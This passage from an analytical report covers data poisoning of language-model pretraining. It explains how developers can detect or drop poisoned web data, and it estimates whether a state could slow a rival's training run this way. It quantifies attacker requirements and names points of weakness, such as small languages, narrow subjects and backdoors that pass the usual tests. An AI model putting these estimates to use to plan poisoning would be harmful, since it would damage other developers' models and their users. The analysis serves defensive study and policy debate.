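Even a very good loss forecast is too imprecise to detect the poisoning an outsider could manage. *InfoLaw*'s forecasts were off by 0.15% on average, or 0.003 nats at a loss of 2. If a developer investigated only when the loss was 0.006 nats above the forecast, noise would have to ruin nearly 40% of a 15-trillion-token dataset before they investigated. This check is better suited to catching serious accidents, such as a software fault that scrambles much of the training data.

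### Harm that average loss misses

Fluent false text is the hardest kind to detect. If half the articles about adjusting bicycle brakes give the wrong direction, as in the earlier example, how visible the harm is depends on what the developer measures:

| Measurement | Rise in nats | Runs needed on each side, if σ is 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on general text, 0.1% of it about brake repair | 0.000001 | About 40 million |
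| Average loss on articles about brake repair | 0.001 | About 40 |
| Loss on the word that gives the direction | 0.69 | 1 |

The loss on a single word would vary much more between seeds than the average loss does, but even with σ at 0.2, two runs would be enough to detect the damage. Someone who knows which word to check can therefore easily see damage that is invisible in the average. Standard benchmarks can miss it too, as they did in the medical misinformation study.

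Some harm appears only in large runs. Penedo and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary dataset of 20 trillion tokens made of 100 identical snapshots, so that every document appears 100 times. A random sample of a billion tokens contains hardly any document twice, but in a sample of a trillion tokens, most documents appear several times and some up to 16 times. A proxy run on the billion-token sample would therefore miss the repetition, even though 100 copies was close to the most harmful number in the experiments by Hernandez and colleagues. Counting the copies directly would take less compute and be more reliable.

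Small models also can't reveal damage to abilities they don't have. In *DataDecide*, predictions of accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to guessing, even when they were based on the probabilities the small models gave to answers rather than the number they got right. If a poisoned dataset damaged a large model's mathematical ability, proxy runs of this size could easily miss it.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because text that harms a small model can help a larger one. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, raw web text gave the worst results with little compute and the best with more. Magnusson and colleagues also saw the curves for different datasets cross often as models grew, although they had trouble separating real crossings from noise.

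### When the test text is bad

Held-out text is a fair test only if it is clean. Developers often set aside a random part of the training data for testing, in which case the test contains the same poison as the training set. Suppose 3% of it is fluent spam. These losses are invented, but they show how the test can favour the wrong model:

| Model | Loss on clean text | Loss on spam | Average on the contaminated test |
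|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.030 |
| Trained on poisoned data | 2.01 | 1.50 | 1.995 |

The poisoned model has a higher loss on clean text but a lower average loss because it has learned to predict the spam, so a developer who trusted this test would choose the poisoned dataset.

The choice of test text matters even when all of it is clean. When Ru and colleagues added random noise to the training data, loss rose on held-out OpenWebText but fell on text from arXiv and Wikipedia. A developer who tested only on Wikipedia might have concluded that the noise improved the model.

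Several test texts from different sources are safer than one. Private documents, books published before web poisoning began and newly written articles checked by editors would be hard for an attacker to influence. The developer also has to keep the test texts out of the training data, since a model that has memorised them will have a low loss on them however bad the rest of its data was.

### Measuring loss by subject

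Reporting loss for each subject can reveal changes that an average hides. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity by source and subject for models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu. The last column converts the difference to nats, and a negative number means the FineWeb-Edu model did better.

| Test text | FineWeb perplexity | FineWeb-Edu perplexity | Difference in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, general sample | 8.74 | 8.61 | −0.02 |
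| Wikipedia, mathematics | 12.70 | 9.90 | −0.25 |
| Wikipedia, nutrition | 10.09 | 8.49 | −0.17 |
| Wikipedia, mass media | 14.35 | 18.13 | +0.23 |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.67 | 19.04 | +0.33 |

The two models look almost equally good on the general sample, but the results by subject show large gains in some areas and large losses in others. A filter caused these differences, but an average could also hide the effect of poison aimed at one subject.

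Testing more subjects also produces more false alarms, and a short test text for a narrow subject can give an erratic result. A sensible procedure would be to flag the subjects with higher loss, train new models with different seeds, and investigate only the subjects where the increase appears again. This still wouldn't catch most individual false claims, which barely change the average loss even for their own subject.

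### Leaving out one source

To find which source is responsible, a developer can train one model on the full mixture and others on versions that each leave out one source. *DataDecide* includes versions of Dolma without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit, and without Flan, a collection of instruction examples. If a model does better without a source, that source was probably harmful or took the place of more useful data.

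Leaving out one source at a time works best for large, distinctive sources. Leaving out one of 96 snapshots changes only about 1% of the data, so even if a tenth of the snapshot were noise, removing the snapshot would lower the loss in a 27-billion-token run by only about 0.0001 nats. Training on the snapshot alone is much more informative. A small forum may not have enough text for its own run, but a developer could mix it with trusted text at a much higher share than usual, which would magnify any effect.

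The same runs could help detect false claims. The developer could ask each model thousands of factual questions and look for answers that change when a source is missing. If a model gives the wrong direction for turning the brake adjuster only when its training data includes a certain forum, the developer can check what that forum says. The developer wouldn't need to know the right answers in advance, but the questions would have to cover the poisoned subject. If several sources repeated the same false claim, leaving out any one of them might not change the answer, so the developer would have to leave them out in groups.

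## Whether poisoned web data could slow a rival's training run

The people who have poisoned web text so far are mostly activists, researchers and annoyed website owners. A state would have much more money and might have a stronger motive. For example, it might expect a rival's next frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to bring a military advantage, and want to delay it without an open attack.

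### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known argument that states will sabotage one another's AI projects. They expect that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each would disable the other's project before that happened, and the threat of sabotage would discourage both from seeking sole control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

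Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that runs from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. At the covert sabotage stage, insiders could tamper with the training data or the model's parameters, and hackers could quietly interfere with training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The list of possible cyberattacks also includes poisoning data, but they don't say that this should be done through public web pages. They argue that training runs are hard to predict even without sabotage, which makes sabotage harder to detect.

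The effects of poisoned data could go unnoticed among the many ordinary problems of a training run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, counts 376 abnormal jumps in loss during the pretraining of its largest model, including those in stretches that the engineers later discarded. At one point the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times.

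Critics doubt that sabotage would stop a determined rival. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the AI risk research institute MIRI, points out that developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining and can return to a version from before the damage, so sabotage delays a project without preventing it. In tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a developer can move training to another site, and that even a cyberattack could lead to a dangerous escalation.

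Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, and can deter even if nobody knows who did it. A rival that expects sabotage has to spend resources defending itself, even if no attack comes.

Even if that is right, web poisoning makes a poor deterrent because it would take effect too late. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter a rival from using a huge fleet of AIs to design the next generation without human help. The models in such a fleet have already finished pretraining, so poison published in response would reach only a later model, months afterwards. It would also stay in archived crawls even if the rival backed down. The attacker would struggle to tell whether the poison had worked, too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China can't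 reliably observe each other's frontier development.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, come closer to discussing the web route. They note that an outsider can poison public datasets, but call this a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't control what survives filtering. They think benchmarks would reveal a general loss of ability fairly easily. They also consider state sabotage of this kind unlikely at current capability levels, though plausible once AI becomes central to weapons. Their report opens with a fictional scenario in which Chinese operatives flood public code repositories with poisoned data, but the operatives want a backdoor rather than a worse model, and they first break into the target company to learn how its filters work.

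No strategist in this debate seems to have proposed poisoning the open web to slow a rival. The people who want to damage models this way, such as Poison Fountain's organisers, are activists.

### The price of a month's delay

Suppose the rival's training run lasts 90 days and uses 15 trillion tokens. Random noise costs roughly its own share of the data, so if the poison rate by tokens is p, the developer has to train longer to get through the same amount of clean text:

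extra days = 90 × p / (1 − p)

| Poison rate | Extra days |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 4.7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 25% | 30 |
| 50% | 90 |

A delay of one day is hardly worth a covert operation. For a month, the attacker needs a quarter of the final data, which means adding 5 trillion poisoned tokens to the 15 trillion clean ones. If 5.5% of the text survives curation, as in the comment simulation by Graf and colleagues, the attacker has to publish

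5 trillion / 0.055 ≈ 91 trillion tokens

and the crawler has to collect all of it.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later revised, estimate how much text there is to compare this with:

| Text | Estimated tokens | 91 trillion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All of Common Crawl | 130 trillion (range 100–260) | 70% |
| All pages in Google's index | 510 trillion (range 130–2,100) | 18% |
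| Everything people uploaded in 2024, public or not | 180–500 trillion | 18–51% |

By their figures, an average page has about 1,750 tokens, so the attacker would need 52 billion pages, or about 22 complete Common Crawl snapshots made up entirely of poisoned pages. If Common Crawl collected 85 pages a month from each site, as it did from the Nepenthes maze, the attacker would need about 50 million websites to deliver the poison within a year.

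A large state could afford to write the text. At the price per token in the medical misinformation study, 91 trillion tokens would cost around $450 million. Getting crawlers to collect the text would be much harder, and it is difficult to imagine doing so in secret.

The estimate also overstates the harm an attacker could do, because it combines the harm of random noise with the rate at which normal web pages survive filtering. Random tokens mostly fail the filters. Fluent false articles pass more easily, but a model still learns grammar, vocabulary and many true facts from them, so they probably slow training by less than their share of the data. *K2-Horizon* uses similar reasoning to justify training on mathematical solutions without checking the answers, since a wrong solution still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps.

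The rival could also stop training on schedule instead of accepting the delay. By the Chinchilla formula, this would raise its loss by about 0.0035 nats. OpenAI's models were improving by that much roughly every eight days in 2026, according to the trend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different kinds of text, but it suggests that losing a month of training could set a frontier developer back by much less than a month.

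### Better conditions for the attacker

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The goal is still to destroy a quarter of the effective data.

| Changed assumption | Poisoned tokens in the final data | Tokens to publish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 trillion | 91 trillion |
| Each poisoned token ruins two tokens' worth of data | 2.1 trillion | 39 trillion |
| Harm follows the rule for wrong yes-or-no labels | 1.1 trillion | 20 trillion |
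| Half of the poison survives | 5 trillion | 10 trillion |
| The target is a subject making up 0.1% of the text | 5 billion | 91 billion |
| The target is a language with a billion clean tokens | 0.3 billion | 6 billion |

The second row assumes that noise scattered through good documents also spoils some of the text around it. This may overstate the harm, since Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that training is fairly robust to moderate corruption. To scatter noise that way, an outsider would have to alter other people's pages. The third row uses the (1 − 2η)² formula, which may not apply to text at all. Even if that formula held and half the poison survived, the attacker would need 2.2 trillion tokens, or more than a billion pages. That is about half of one snapshot. Poison Fountain's own feed got 14 pages into six snapshots.

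Weak filters help an attacker only with poison that stricter filters would have removed, such as noise. If filters remove poison and ordinary pages at the same rate, poison makes up the same share of the final data as it did of the crawl, however strict the filters are. Weak filters matter more for a small developer that skips most of the cleaning than for a frontier company.

Smaller languages are much more exposed. *CCNet* (2019), an early project to extract text in many languages from Common Crawl, processed one snapshot and got 532 billion tokens of English, 101 billion of Russian and 92 billion of Chinese. Only 27 of its 174 languages had more than a billion tokens. For a language with about a billion, a well-funded campaign could publish 6 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million pages. More recent datasets combine many snapshots, so the amount of text to poison has grown.

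But damaging a frontier model's ability in a small language wouldn't do much to delay the model. Text in languages other than English makes up roughly 7% of the pretraining mixture in *K2-Horizon*, spread over 17 languages. If the poisoning targeted a narrow subject, such as veterinary medicine, the rival's model would be weak in that subject but still finished on time.

### Damage to the attacker's own side

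An attacker can't easily confine web poison to one country's developers. Meituan in China built CuraWeb from Common Crawl, the American dataset Dolma 3 comes mostly from the same archive, and so does much of the web text behind *K2-Horizon*. Poison in a public snapshot would reach everyone who uses it, including companies in the attacking state and its allies.

The attacking state could give its own companies a list of the poisoned pages so that those companies could exclude them. But the list would have to cover millions of sites, and anyone who received it could leak it, which would let the rival filter out the same pages. If the state shared the list with no one, the poison would harm domestic developers as well as foreign ones. As with Poison Fountain, the harm would probably fall more on universities and small companies than on the intended target, the rival's largest company.

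Poisoning text in the rival's main language might be more selective, but this works badly against a rival that trains mainly on English, because almost everyone else trains on English too.

### Dropping the bad data

A developer that suspects poisoning can leave out a period or group of sites, because old snapshots stay clean and Common Crawl records the address and date of each page. Leaving out the newest 12 of 104 snapshots would remove roughly a tenth of the crawl. Under the Chinchilla formula, removing that much data would raise the training loss by only about 0.001 nats. The main drawback would be that the model knows less about recent events.

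Good records let a developer respond more precisely. For *K2-Horizon*, the developers labelled 6.75 trillion tokens of web text by quality, topic and format. With labels like these, a developer can remove one suspicious category and keep the rest of the data from the same months.

Developers can also change the data during a run. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* trained on 7.05 trillion tokens of one mixture and then on 8.05 trillion tokens of another, keeping what it had already learned. The software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. The engineers went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times, but never by more than 4,217 of the run's 450,000 steps, which would be less than a day of training in a 90-day run.

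Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps most when bad data arrives all at once. Developers normally shuffle documents before training, so a poisoned crawl would be spread evenly over the run, and every checkpoint after the start would have trained on some of it. Removing the poison and continuing would usually make more sense than going back. If a quarter of the data was noise and the developer discovered this halfway through, they would have lost about 11 days instead of 30.

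### How much new web text a frontier model needs

The largest AI companies don't publish what share of their training text comes from recent web pages, or how much they license from publishers, but open reports from 2026 show that developers now generate a great deal of their training text. In *K2-Horizon*, about 10 trillion tokens of a 22-trillion-token corpus are synthetic. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mixture with over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. To poison a quarter of the K2-Horizon corpus, an attacker would have to replace nearly half of the part that isn't synthetic, which includes old books, academic papers and code as well as web pages.

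Some of this text has little connection to the current web. The synthetic part of *K2-Horizon* includes worked solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems, and 259 million tasks that a language model made up to teach programming. Nearly 17% of the corpus is problem-solving with the reasoning written out. Existing models wrote these solutions, and poison published today can't affect a model that has already finished training.

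Other synthetic text still depends on web pages. About 6.5 trillion tokens in the Trinity mixture are rephrased web text. In *K2-Horizon*, 3.2 trillion tokens came from a model that answered questions using documents retrieved from a collection of 994 million web pages. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes nearly all garbled poison but keeps about two-thirds of false claims. Synthetic data therefore protects a model much better from noise than from a consistent false claim, which could end up in several rewritten versions.

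*It's All Training* (2026) introduces an extreme case, a fully synthetic pretraining corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Its developers trained a 600-million-parameter model on it, which is tiny by frontier standards, so the result doesn't show that a frontier developer could stop using web data. But a team can check 50,000 articles far more thoroughly than billions of web pages.

The shortage of good text, however, is a reason to think poisoning could slow a rival. According to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), frontier pretraining is now limited more by data than by computing power, because high-quality human writing isn't growing fast enough. Villalobos and colleagues projected that, if past trends continued, models would use up roughly the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. A developer that has already used all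 the good text it can find has less to replace a bad crawl with. It can repeat older text or generate more, but repetition becomes less useful with each pass.

### How a weak attack could still cause a long delay

The token estimate leaves out staff time. Hugging Face never fully explained why some FineWeb crawls produced worse models, though there was no sign of an attack. A developer who knew that a hostile state was publishing poisoned data might have to investigate every odd benchmark score. If a few experienced engineers spent weeks on false alarms, that could delay a project more than 1% noise would.

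Losing trust in web data could also do more harm than the poison. A developer might stop using new crawls even if only a tiny part of them was bad, and its models would become increasingly out of date on recent software, laws and events. Live search can fill some of the gaps, but the attacker can publish false pages there too. The developer could instead pay for licensed news and software documentation. This would protect the model but require money and negotiation.

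The worst case for the rival is discovering the poisoning after training has finished. If the poisoning had only made the model worse overall, the rival wouldn't normally need to start again, because it could train the existing model further on clean text. It might start again if it feared a backdoor, since a model with a backdoor can pass all the usual tests. In the scenario from Banerjee and Aarne, the company discovers the backdoor after nine months, and its customers have to replace the code the model wrote because nobody can tell which parts are safe.

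A large amount of obvious, crude poison could raise the same fear by making the developer wonder what else the attacker had planted. The fear would be reasonable even if the developer found very little poison, because a few hundred documents can be enough for a backdoor. Retraining from scratch would delay the developer by the full 90 days, as long as the delay from noise in half of the data.
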